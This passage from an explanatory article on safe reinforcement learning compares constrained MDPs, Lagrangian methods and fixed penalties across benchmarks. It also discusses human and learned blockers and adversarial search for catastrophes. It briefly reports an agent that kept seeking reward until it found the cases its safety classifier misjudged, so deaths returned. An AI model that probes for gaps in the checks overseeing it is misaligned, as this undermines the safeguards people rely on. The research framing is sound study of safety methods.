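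Under a constraint, the best action in one state can also depend on how often episodes start in another, which never matters in an ordinary MDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Csaba Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but lowers a second score by 1. An agent that starts on the right adds 1 to both. Only the first step counts, and the second score must average at least 0 across episodes. If 80 per cent of episodes start on the left, the agent should stay there in 75 per cent of those episodes. If only half start there, it should always move.

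### Why strong duality does not help

The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a penalty, subtracting λ times the excess over the limit from the return. For any Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return within the limit. *Strong duality* means that the lowest of these upper bounds equals that return, and it holds for constrained MDPs under mild conditions.

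In the two-state example, the Lagrangian is 0.1θ − λ(0.1θ − 0.01). Its maximum is 0.1 − 0.09λ when λ is below 1, reached by always taking the risk, and 0.01λ when λ is above 1, reached by never taking it. The bound given by this maximum is lowest at λ = 1, which corresponds to the penalty of 10, and there it equals the right policy's return of 0.01.

Strong duality therefore gives the right return and the right multiplier, but it guarantees only that the right policy is among those that maximise the Lagrangian at that multiplier. Here the multiplier is λ = 1, where every policy maximises the Lagrangian. An agent trained with it may always take the risky action and run ten times the permitted risk, or never take it and earn no return. Massiani and colleagues conclude that strong duality alone guarantees neither safety nor optimality.

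Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, you can expect to break even by always playing rock, but the opponent could then switch to paper. Similarly, always taking the risk is optimal only if λ stays at 1, and a training algorithm that detected the excess would raise λ.

### Adding the multipliers to the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses this movement. In its example, an agent patrols a base and two areas. From the base, the agent has to go to one of the areas. From an area, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each area and as much of the rest as possible at the base. An optimal policy picks between the two available actions with equal probability at every step, which divides the time equally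 among the three places.

Suppose the designer combines the requirements into one reward of 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in area 1 and λ₂ in area 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step, which is as often as it can. Even if it alternates between the areas, it spends only a quarter of its time in each. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles in that area for good. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns 1 per step. No choice of weights makes the agent prefer a policy that meets the requirements.

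One remedy is to include the multipliers in the agent's state. In training, the agent learns to act for every combination of multipliers, each of which defines an ordinary reward. Once the agent is in use, the usual update keeps adjusting the multipliers, so each one records how far the agent has fallen short in its area. When the multiplier for area 1 is high enough, the agent goes there and stays until the shortfall has shrunk.

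The agent could also repeat a fixed timetable: base, area 1, area 1, base, area 2, area 2. This gives each place a third of the time without randomness, but the agent has to remember where it is in the timetable. The multipliers provide a similar memory without requiring the designer to work out a timetable.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1 and that its reward is close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin and that the agent has learned the best policy for each combination of multipliers. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions respectively, and it succeeded in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

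A standard method that updates the policy and the multipliers together met the patrol requirements on average, but only while it kept learning, and it reacted slowly. One multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do in area 1.

Like the result of Yu and colleagues, the guarantee covers only long-run averages, so it suits a patrol but not a rule against collisions.

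### Can one reward express every goal?

These examples are relevant to the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári presented constrained MDPs as a challenge to this hypothesis.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over sequences of observations and actions. It proves that a reward and a discount function can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns delay. Constrained problems can violate two of them, *independence* and *continuity*.

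Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A after mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample with abstract payoffs. A delivery robot with a 1 per cent limit on its crash risk has the same structure:

| Option | Expected reward | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: slow route | 1 | 0% |
| B: fast route | 10 | 2% |
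| C: stay parked | 0 | 0% |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0% |
| Coin toss between B and C | 5 | 1% |

The slow route is better than the fast one because the fast one exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether to take the chosen route or stay parked, the fast route is within the limit and earns more, so the preference reverses.

Suppose a fourth option, D, earns 10 at a risk of exactly 1 per cent, so that D is better than A and A is better than B. Continuity requires some mixture of D and B to be exactly as good as A. But D alone is better than A, and adding even a tiny chance of B pushes the risk above 1 per cent and makes the mixture worse than A, so no mixture is exactly as good as A. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient to describe preferences.

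Bowling and colleagues reply to Szepesvári that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. The reward hypothesis then holds for every goal that satisfies the axioms, and the dispute becomes about whether a reasonable goal must satisfy them.

A crash does the same harm whether or not a coin toss led to it, so tossing a coin arguably should not make the fast route acceptable. A designer who cares only about the harm should give each crash a fixed penalty. But a regulator who permits one crash per hundred trips is limiting the rate across a whole fleet. If half the robots take the fast route and the other half stay parked, the fleet stays within that limit, so it is not irrational to reject the fast route for every robot but accept a coin toss between it and staying parked. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the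 same reasoning to an animal that gathers food within a risk budget. The animal's best policy may be to forage half the time, but under any single reward, always foraging or never foraging is at least as good.

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, even when they include no limit on risk. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers rewards that depend only on the agent's latest step. Suppose an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states, and the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. There are two such policies, and a reward that makes both optimal must make both actions optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states is then also optimal, which the designer wanted to rule out. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task or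 determine that none exists.

### Optimal policies and rankings of policies

Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what counts as a task, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a task is a single policy that assigns one action to each state, some reward always makes that policy optimal, such as 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. But if a task is a ranking of all policies, a reward can express a combination of several objectives only when that combination ranks policies the same way as a fixed weighted sum of the objectives.

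A constraint doesn't rank policies by a fixed weighting of reward and risk. Skalse and Abate rank policies within the limit by their reward and policies over the limit by how far they exceed it. With a 1 per cent limit on risk, a policy with a reward of 5 and a risk of 0.8 per cent ranks above one with a reward of 4 and a risk of 0.2 per cent. But a policy with a reward of 5 and a risk of 1.8 per cent ranks below one with a reward of 4 and a risk of 1.2 per cent. In both pairs, the policies differ by 1 in reward and by 0.6 percentage points in risk, so any fixed weighting must favour the riskier policy in both pairs or in neither. The exceptions are trivial, such as a limit that every policy meets.

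Skalse and Abate prefer to define tasks as rankings of policies because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy. The reward then also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces. This matters even when the designer allows no risk. With a penalty of 100 and no discounting, a policy that earns 5 and fails from 1 per cent of its starting states scores 4, so the reward ranks it above a safe policy that earns 3. If the penalty is large enough to make the optimal policy safe, some safe policy scores more than 4, but the agent may never find it.

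Skalse and Abate also study rules about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any particular environment, some reward expresses such a rule, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. A rule against entering irrecoverable states is an example. A car brakes less well on wet roads, so its designer would have to penalise different combinations of speed and distance in the rain.

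### What a richer state can restore

A reward can express some goals only if the state records enough of the past. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best policy is to choose the other number, so that the total is always 1. An agent that has forgotten the first number cannot follow this policy. Once the state includes that number, an ordinary reward can express the goal.

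*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the safety cost accumulated so far to the state, much as *Sauté RL* adds the remaining budget. If an episode exceeds the budget, the agent loses reward equal to λ times the episode's total safety cost. With an infinite λ, every episode has to stay within the budget, as in *Sauté RL*.

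A large enough finite λ guarantees that the *average* cost stays within the budget, but the resulting policy may have a lower return than the best policy that meets this limit. A large λ can also limit how often episodes exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, and the best return is 100 without any constraint but 80 if no episode may exceed the budget. Taking risks can then add at most 20 to the agent's return. With λ = 80, every episode over budget incurs a penalty of at least 80 × 25 = 2,000, so at most 1 per cent of episodes can exceed the budget.

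Jiang and colleagues obtain an exact equivalence by applying a fixed penalty, λ, to each episode that goes over budget. The agent's policy is optimal for *some* limit on the share of such episodes. But λ determines that limit, so a designer who wants a limit of exactly 1 per cent has to search for the right λ, and there may not be one.

Keeping track of past costs does not help in the two-state example, because the agent chooses before anything has happened. A reward that depends on history still gives the safe action one expected return and the risky action another. Any mixture of the two has an expected return between them, so taking the risk 10 per cent of the time can never be strictly better than both always taking it and never taking it.

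### The case against fixed penalties in deep learning

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025, revised 2026) extends the argument to deep learning in general. When a network must meet a requirement such as a fairness limit or a memory budget, designers usually add the restricted quantity, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, to the training loss. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Their criticism doesn't cover classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a model violates a limit.

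Their first argument is that a suitable penalty coefficient may not exist. An example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest permitted x, π/6, where cos x is 0.866. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x for a fixed coefficient c. The graph of this sum is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which is more cautious than necessary. With the theoretically correct multiplier, 0.577, π/6 is the *highest* point of the arch.

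This is worse than the two-state example, where the right policy at least tied with the others. However, a policy can randomise, whereas the cosine problem requires a single x. If you could choose each end half the time, sin x and cos x would both average 0.5, and for cos x that is better than 0.866. Mixing policies closes the gap in a constrained MDP, but the gap can return if the designer requires a deterministic policy.

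Ramirez and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method with an adjustable multiplier on the cosine problem. It found the correct solution at every limit they tested, but only with the kind of damping that Stooke and colleagues used. Without damping, the method oscillated or stopped at one of the ends. When the loss and the constraint are both convex (bowl-shaped), a penalty with the right fixed coefficient gives the constrained solution, but with deep networks they are rarely both convex.

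The second argument is that a suitable coefficient is hard to find even when one exists. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half of them in class 0, and required it to assign class 0 an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values between 0 and 100 as fixed coefficients, and the same 20 values as step sizes for updating a multiplier. The table shows five of these values.

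| Value | Fixed coefficient: average probability | Fixed coefficient: accuracy | Step size: average probability | Step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly or, at a step size of zero, not at all. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a coefficient that works. The successful multipliers settled at about 1.83, which suggests that such a coefficient would be near that value. The experiment therefore shows only that the useful range of coefficients is narrow.

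In another experiment, an image classifier was allowed to use about half of its weights. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven full training runs, whereas earlier work had reached such a target in one run with a multiplier. But accuracy on the training data stayed between 99.96 and 100 per cent in all seven runs, so a poor coefficient did little harm in this case. Updating a multiplier made each run about 5 per cent slower for the simple classifier and less than 2 per cent slower for the image classifier.

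The third argument concerns accountability. A designer who raises a permitted failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent changes a number that others can read and challenge. Lowering a penalty from 100 to 50 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can still measure how often the finished model fails, but with a penalty there is no stated limit to compare the result with. A team could partly fix this by publishing a limit and testing the finished model against it, although training would still not aim at that limit.

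Constraints can create an accountability problem because the best policy that satisfies them may choose actions at random. Szepesvári notes that it is hard to justify a self-driving car whose behaviour depends on chance. The best deterministic policy can be much worse, and checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty is often the better choice for something the designer only wants to discourage, especially when there is no meaningful threshold. They also accept that a penalty fits into standard training without extra machinery and often gives acceptable results after moderate tuning. But they argue that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a non-negotiable requirement.

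They therefore advise designers to decide first whether a limit is a preference or a requirement. If it is a requirement, they recommend building it into the model where possible, for example with an output layer that can produce only permitted values. For large networks where this is impossible, they suggest starting with the Lagrangian method and adding damping if it oscillates.

They also accept that constrained training can be difficult. Estimates from small batches make the multiplier fluctuate, training can diverge, and damping adds settings to tune. They think this calls for better constrained methods, because training with a fixed penalty is subject to the same noise and also requires the designer to find the coefficient. With either approach, a model that meets its limit on the training data may not meet it on new data.

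## What do side-by-side experiments show?

Each approach has beaten the other in published experiments, but few experiments compare the two on equal terms. Some give only one side a model of the environment, and others compare a tuned method with an untuned penalty. If we allow for these differences, the results suggest that a well-chosen fixed penalty can be as safe as a constrained method, but that finding the right penalty size requires searching. They also suggest that both kinds of agent do better with a separate estimate of danger.

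### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that many later comparisons use. A simple point robot, a car or a four-legged machine has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as forbidden zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes every episode. The environment gives a reward for progress on the task and a separate safety cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe contact.

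Ray and colleagues kept the reward and cost signals separate because a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. They add that a fixed penalty does not keep the agent within a limit during training, even if the final policy is safe. Unlike a penalty, a budget also sets a level below which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain in safety.

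Five kinds of agent trained on the 18 environments that contain hazards, with three runs each, episodes of 1,000 steps and a safety-cost budget of 25. PPO and TRPO ignored the safety cost, and the other three agents tried to keep within the budget. The table gives averages relative to PPO.

| Agent | Return | Excess over the budget after training | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
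| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents nearly met the budget but earned at most a third of PPO's return. With the four-legged robot they earned at most 5 per cent of PPO's return, so their cost there was low partly because they failed to learn the task. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost.

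The benchmark compared two ways of enforcing a constraint, so these scores do not show that penalties work better than constraints. Ray and colleagues describe the Lagrangian agents as using "adaptive penalties", but the algorithm adjusted those penalties to meet the same budget that CPO had. PPO and TRPO received no penalty, so the benchmark did not test a fixed penalty.

The result contradicted the earlier study by Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO controlled costs better than the Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to CPO's approximation errors, which matter more in these harder environments. They also did not test the strongest version of CPO, because they left out the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues used to offset such errors.

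### Where penalties did better

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their Minmax penalty on PointGoal1-Hard, a version of a Safety Gym task in which the point robot moves to a series of goals. In their version, hitting a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO using the Minmax penalty with plain TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO, averaging over ten runs. The two constrained agents had a budget of 0, the best setting the researchers found.

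All three baselines earned high returns but often collided, and their episodes were short. They had learned to collect reward quickly at a high risk of crashing. The agent with the Minmax penalty failed far less often and still learned the task, though its return was lower. Because every collision gave a reward of −1, plain TRPO in effect had a small fixed penalty, which was not enough to prevent frequent collisions.

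The constrained agents may have done badly because a collision ended the episode. This limited the total cost of an episode to 1, so the usual budget of 25 would never have restrained the agent. Even with a budget of 0, each plain update raises the multiplier λ by at most the learning rate. In the original task, an agent with a cost of 60 per episode and a budget of 25 would raise λ 35 times as fast. If the learning rate suited the original task, λ may have stayed too low in the new one.

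Nangue Tasse and colleagues also ran the original task, in which the robot continues after touching a hazard. They gave the constrained agents a budget of 25 and applied the Minmax penalty at every unsafe step. The penalised agent was still the safest during training, but it struggled to collect reward. This result does not contradict the theory behind the penalty, which assumes that an unsafe state ends the episode. But the result limits the penalty's advantage to failures that end the task, such as wrecking the robot.

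Thomas and colleagues' results also favoured a penalty. They trained four simulated robots to move forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Cheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. An episode ended when a robot fell or the Cheetah's head touched the ground. They compared return with the total number of failures during training, averaged over five runs. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, uses the penalty from their theory and a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's movements.

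The baselines included Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, RCPO and SQRL, which combines a multiplier with a filter that rejects risky actions. The penalised agent reached similar or higher returns with a fraction of their failures. But all of these baselines were model-free, so they could learn about falls only from actual falls, while the penalised agent could also learn from falls its model predicted.

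Thomas and colleagues ran the same model-based algorithm without a penalty, and it learned about as quickly but failed more often. When they set the penalty by hand, larger values led to fewer failures and slower learning. They did not test a constrained agent with the same model, which would show whether the penalty or the model explains the advantage over the baselines.

The baselines' settings may also have limited their performance. On the Hopper, the safety critic discounted future failures by a factor of 0.6 per step, and the risk threshold was 0.3. An inevitable failure has an estimated risk of 0.36 when it is two steps away, but only 0.22 when it is three steps away. Recovery RL would therefore have intervened at most two steps before an inevitable fall, whereas the penalised agent's model predicted ten steps ahead. The researchers tuned the discount factor and the threshold for Recovery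 RL, trying three values of each, and reused them for the other baselines.

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) later compared the two approaches without a world model. It trained SORL, an agent whose reward depends on a safety critic. The critic estimates how dangerous each action is, and the higher the estimate, the less of any positive reward the agent receives. When the agent fails, it also receives the penalty from Thomas and colleagues' formula. The seven tasks included walking under a speed limit, flying in a circle inside a narrow safe area, and turning an egg in a robot hand without crushing it. In all seven, failure ended the episode.

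Honari and colleagues compared SORL with five other safe-learning methods, including Recovery RL, RCPO and a Lagrangian method, and with an agent that had only the failure penalty. In two of the seven tasks, SORL was the best on both return and safety. In three it was clearly safer with comparable returns, and in the other two it earned higher returns with nearly the best safety. A reward-based method without a world model can therefore beat constrained ones. SORL also did better than the penalty-only agent, so the critic's warnings helped beyond the failure penalty itself.

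Honari and colleagues present SORL as a way to avoid tuning a risk threshold, but they chose a different setting for each task to control how aggressively the agent pursues reward. A more aggressive setting helped a two-legged walking robot, while a four-legged one needed a more cautious setting.

### Giving the agent a separate estimate of danger

Mani and colleagues kept the constraint and gave the agent more information. They trained a network on the agent's recent experience to estimate how many steps separate each state from an unsafe one. The network outputs a probability for each range of distances, which the agent receives as an additional input. They added this method to CPO, a Lagrangian method with PID control, Sauté RL and CRPO, which alternates between raising the reward and reducing the cost.

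The table shows the results for CPO, averaged over five runs. The failures and costs are those incurred during training.

| Task | Performance: CPO | Performance: CPO with the extra input | Safety: CPO | Safety: CPO with the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | return 4,154 | return 7,176 | 6,667 failures | 4,797 failures |
| Driving in traffic | 8.8% success | 47% success | total cost 2,715 | total cost 1,997 |
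| Reaching goals (PointGoal1) | return 6.25 | return 11.63 | cost per step 0.0161 | cost per step 0.0149 |
| Pressing buttons (PointButton1) | return 0.91 | return 2.21 | cost per step 0.0164 | cost per step 0.0153 |

The other three methods also improved on both measures in every task, though some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Mani and colleagues also trained the network on the button task and reused it unchanged on the goal task, where the agent learned faster and met its limit sooner.

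All eight agents were constrained, so this experiment does not test whether constraints work better than penalties. It does suggest that constrained agents, like penalised ones, can become too timid. When Mani and colleagues lowered CPO's cost limit in the pen task to 0.01, the agent learned nothing about the task and stopped moving. A penalty made the agent just as timid in the island environment when it did not know its distance from the water.

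The kind of information also matters. CPO did not improve when given the current policy's expected risk of failure, which its cost critic already estimates. Sauté RL, which gives the agent its remaining budget as an input, had the most failures in the pen task. The only unsafe event in that task is dropping the pen, and the budget does not change until the pen is dropped, so it gives no warning.

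### Tests that include a fixed penalty

*Safety Filtering While Training* directly tests several penalty sizes. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight inside limits slightly narrower than the path, so following the path exactly would break them. The researchers trained PPO without a penalty and with three fixed penalties, and compared these agents with PPO trained behind a safety filter, a form of shield. The filtered agent also received a small penalty each time the filter corrected it. In the final test, the filter was active for every agent. The table gives averages over five runs.

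| Training method | Training steps that broke a limit | Return in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 78.0% | 208.3 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 |
| Penalty of 1 | 74.5% | 199.1 |
| Safety filter | 0.22% | 214.1 |

Of the penalties, 0.1 was the safest and gave the highest return, but the drone still spent two thirds of its training outside its limits. With penalties above 1, the agent did not converge. The filter nearly eliminated violations, mainly because it had an accurate model of the drone. CPO, which had no such model, did not converge on this task either. The experiment therefore supports using prior knowledge of how the drone moves, but it does not show that a constraint without that knowledge would beat a penalty.

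The gap was smaller when the filter's model was less accurate. To prepare for flights with a real drone, the researchers trained the agents in a more realistic simulation with added noise. A penalty of 1 led to violations on 14.3 per cent of training steps, compared with 2.7 to 11.9 per cent for agents trained with the filter. On the real drone, the penalised agent's return was 311.7, close to the 316.1 of the best agent trained with the filter.

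In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a fixed penalty did as well as CRPO, a constrained method, at training a simulated four-legged robot to walk quickly without tilting too far. When the robot learned from the walking reward alone, it tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 85 per cent probability of breaking its limits. A well-chosen fixed penalty kept it within its limits throughout learning, and it walked at about 0.3 metres per second, as it did with CRPO. With a method that adjusted the reward weights during training, it reached 0.6 metres per second.

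*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares a learned multiplier with several fixed penalty weights. The agent had to follow power demand while keeping temperatures within limits. Small weights such as 0.1 and 0.2 led to heavy violations, and the learned multiplier had the lowest violation rate of all the settings compared.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight environments, also includes a penalised agent. Each agent trained for 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was the only baseline to meet every limit at the two harder levels. The penalised agent, which subtracted the cost from the reward, traded one off against the other. This shows that an arbitrary penalty does not reliably keep the cost within a limit, though a tuned one might have done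 better.

The same penalty can also have different effects in different algorithms. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested penalties between 0 and 1 for entering lava, using an algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others in the same group. When the researchers subtracted the penalty from the reward before this comparison, even a penalty of 0.01 kept the agent out of the lava almost entirely. This is probably because the algorithm rescales the differences within each group. If no attempt in a group reaches the goal, the lava penalty may be the only difference between the attempts, and rescaling makes it large. Scoring the reward and the penalty separately before combining them led the agent to reach its goal more often.

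### Who chose the settings, and which failures count

Fixed penalties often get little tuning in these comparisons. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tested only penalties of 1 and 1,000, and its penalised agents otherwise used the settings of the paper's own method wherever possible. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) matched its agents more closely, giving the fixed-penalty agent the same network, observations and amount of stored experience as the agent with adaptive weights. But it tried only four combinations of fixed weights, each for 250 episodes with a single random seed, while the adaptive agent could adjust its weights throughout training.

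When a paper proposes a penalty, the comparison may favor it, because the researchers have more reason to tune the penalty than the constrained baselines. Ray and colleagues, who proposed neither kind of agent as a new method, tuned each by hand and still warned that their scores might not reflect each agent's best performance.

The ranking can also depend on when researchers count failures. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks score only the return and cost of the final policy. The power plant agent would do well on these benchmarks, although it broke its temperature limits early in training while it learned to follow demand.

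Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cost per step over the whole of training. For a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps, the limit on this average is 0.025. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.010 for the two Safety Gym tasks that Mani and colleagues used. All eight of their agents exceeded it, including those with the extra input, with averages between 0.0104 and 0.0164.

An average can still hide early accidents if training goes on long enough. An agent that fails 1,000 times in its first million steps and never again averages 0.001 failures per step after those million steps, but only 0.0001 after ten million. The total number of failures, which Thomas and colleagues reported, does not fall as training continues.

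Neither measure normally includes failures from the runs researchers use to choose settings. Thomas and colleagues had up to nine combinations of discount factor and risk threshold to try for Recovery RL on each robot. A designer who compares ten penalties on a real robot risks damage in each of ten training runs.

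## What if catastrophic states are not recognised?

In Safety Gym, the simulator labels every unsafe contact. In the real world, a person, sensor or trained classifier has to recognise catastrophic states, and both reward penalties and state constraints depend on that judgement. If a dangerous state is missing from the failure set, the agent can enter it without receiving a penalty or violating a constraint.

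### Dangers that nobody listed

Suppose the warehouse robot from the second section has to cross the room with the gas heater. The shortest route brushes against the heater, but the robot's failure set doesn't include touching it. The robot takes that route whether it has a penalty of a million or a strict constraint. A shield doesn't stop it either, because the designer computed the shield from the same failure set. The robot's measured safety cost stays at zero even after the contact starts a fire.

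Keeping the failure set separate from the reward makes the omission easier to find and fix. A colleague who knows the room can read the set and notice that the heater is missing, without understanding the reward. Once the designer adds it, the correction also applies to the robot's other tasks. A designer who uses penalties can also keep an explicit list of failures. Neither approach prevents the first fire if nobody thinks of the heater.

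### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

A designer can have someone judge each action before the agent carries it out, instead of listing catastrophes in advance. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

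The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A single action at the last moment can avert any of these, so the overseer did not have to play well. Preventing the loss of a point in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

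Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate deaths.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but could still take catastrophic actions after the human phase. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones but never stopped having them. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded the highest return the agents could earn, so it was not too small. In Pong the cause was the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. Even an agent that had mastered the game under the blocker attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes while it kept learning. When the researchers stopped the learning and had the agent always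 take its most probable action, the attempts stopped. The blocker no longer learned from the agent's experience, so it could not forget in this way.

A classifier trained to recognise catastrophes can still be wrong. The first blocker for Road Runner kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, but the death rate then climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Some deaths in this game lead to a higher score, and an agent that keeps searching for reward can come across the cases its classifier misjudges. Intrinsic fear also relies on a learned classifier and has the same weakness. A low error rate on recorded data is weak evidence of safety because the agent does not choose its situations at random.

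Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They could do this without changing the game's reward because the safety labels were stored in a separate file. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when reused with several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

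The main obstacle was labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt to enter the forbidden zone × 120 attempts, or a little over four hours. Attempts were this frequent because the agent was new. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. A more careful agent therefore takes longer to supervise. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, the researchers expected the overseer to need at least a year.

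Later work on robots has tried to reduce this burden. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, which corrective action to take and when to hand back control, while a person remains ready to take over. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward.

### Searching for failures before they happen

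A blocker learns from the situations that arise while someone is watching, but the agent may later meet very different ones. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019), first posted in 2016, proposes looking for such situations in advance. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

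Each episode has a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent should earn as much as possible on average. Separately, an *oracle*, which might be a person in quality assurance, reads the transcript of an episode (the sequence of observations and actions) and decides whether it is catastrophic. The agent cannot consult the oracle while acting, but the oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. The method's performance is measured by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs, and no amount of reward makes up for a catastrophe.

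In its ideal form, the training works as follows:

1. Before each real episode, the algorithm runs the agent in every possible environment.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic transcript, the algorithm adds it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and searches again.
3. When the search finds no more catastrophes, the agent carries out the real episode.

This method combines penalties and constraints. The designer defines safety separately, but the agent learns it through a penalty for accidents that happened only in simulation. If one example is not enough to change the agent's behaviour, the search finds the failure again and adds another example. Christiano argues that this process must end if the underlying learning algorithm is competent.

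The exhaustive search is impossible in practice. With only two possible observations per step, a 50-step episode has about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of observations. Christiano therefore suggests *adversarial training*, in which a second agent acts as the environment and is rewarded for provoking a catastrophe. If this adversary fails to provoke one in a set number of attempts, the real episode goes ahead. This is safe only if the adversary is at least as good at provoking a catastrophe as the real environment is. Christiano thinks the technique has serious problems and will not work on its own.

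In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), people used a software tool to search for failures in a classifier that filtered out text describing injuries, and researchers used those failures to improve it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, which is a reason to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour instead.

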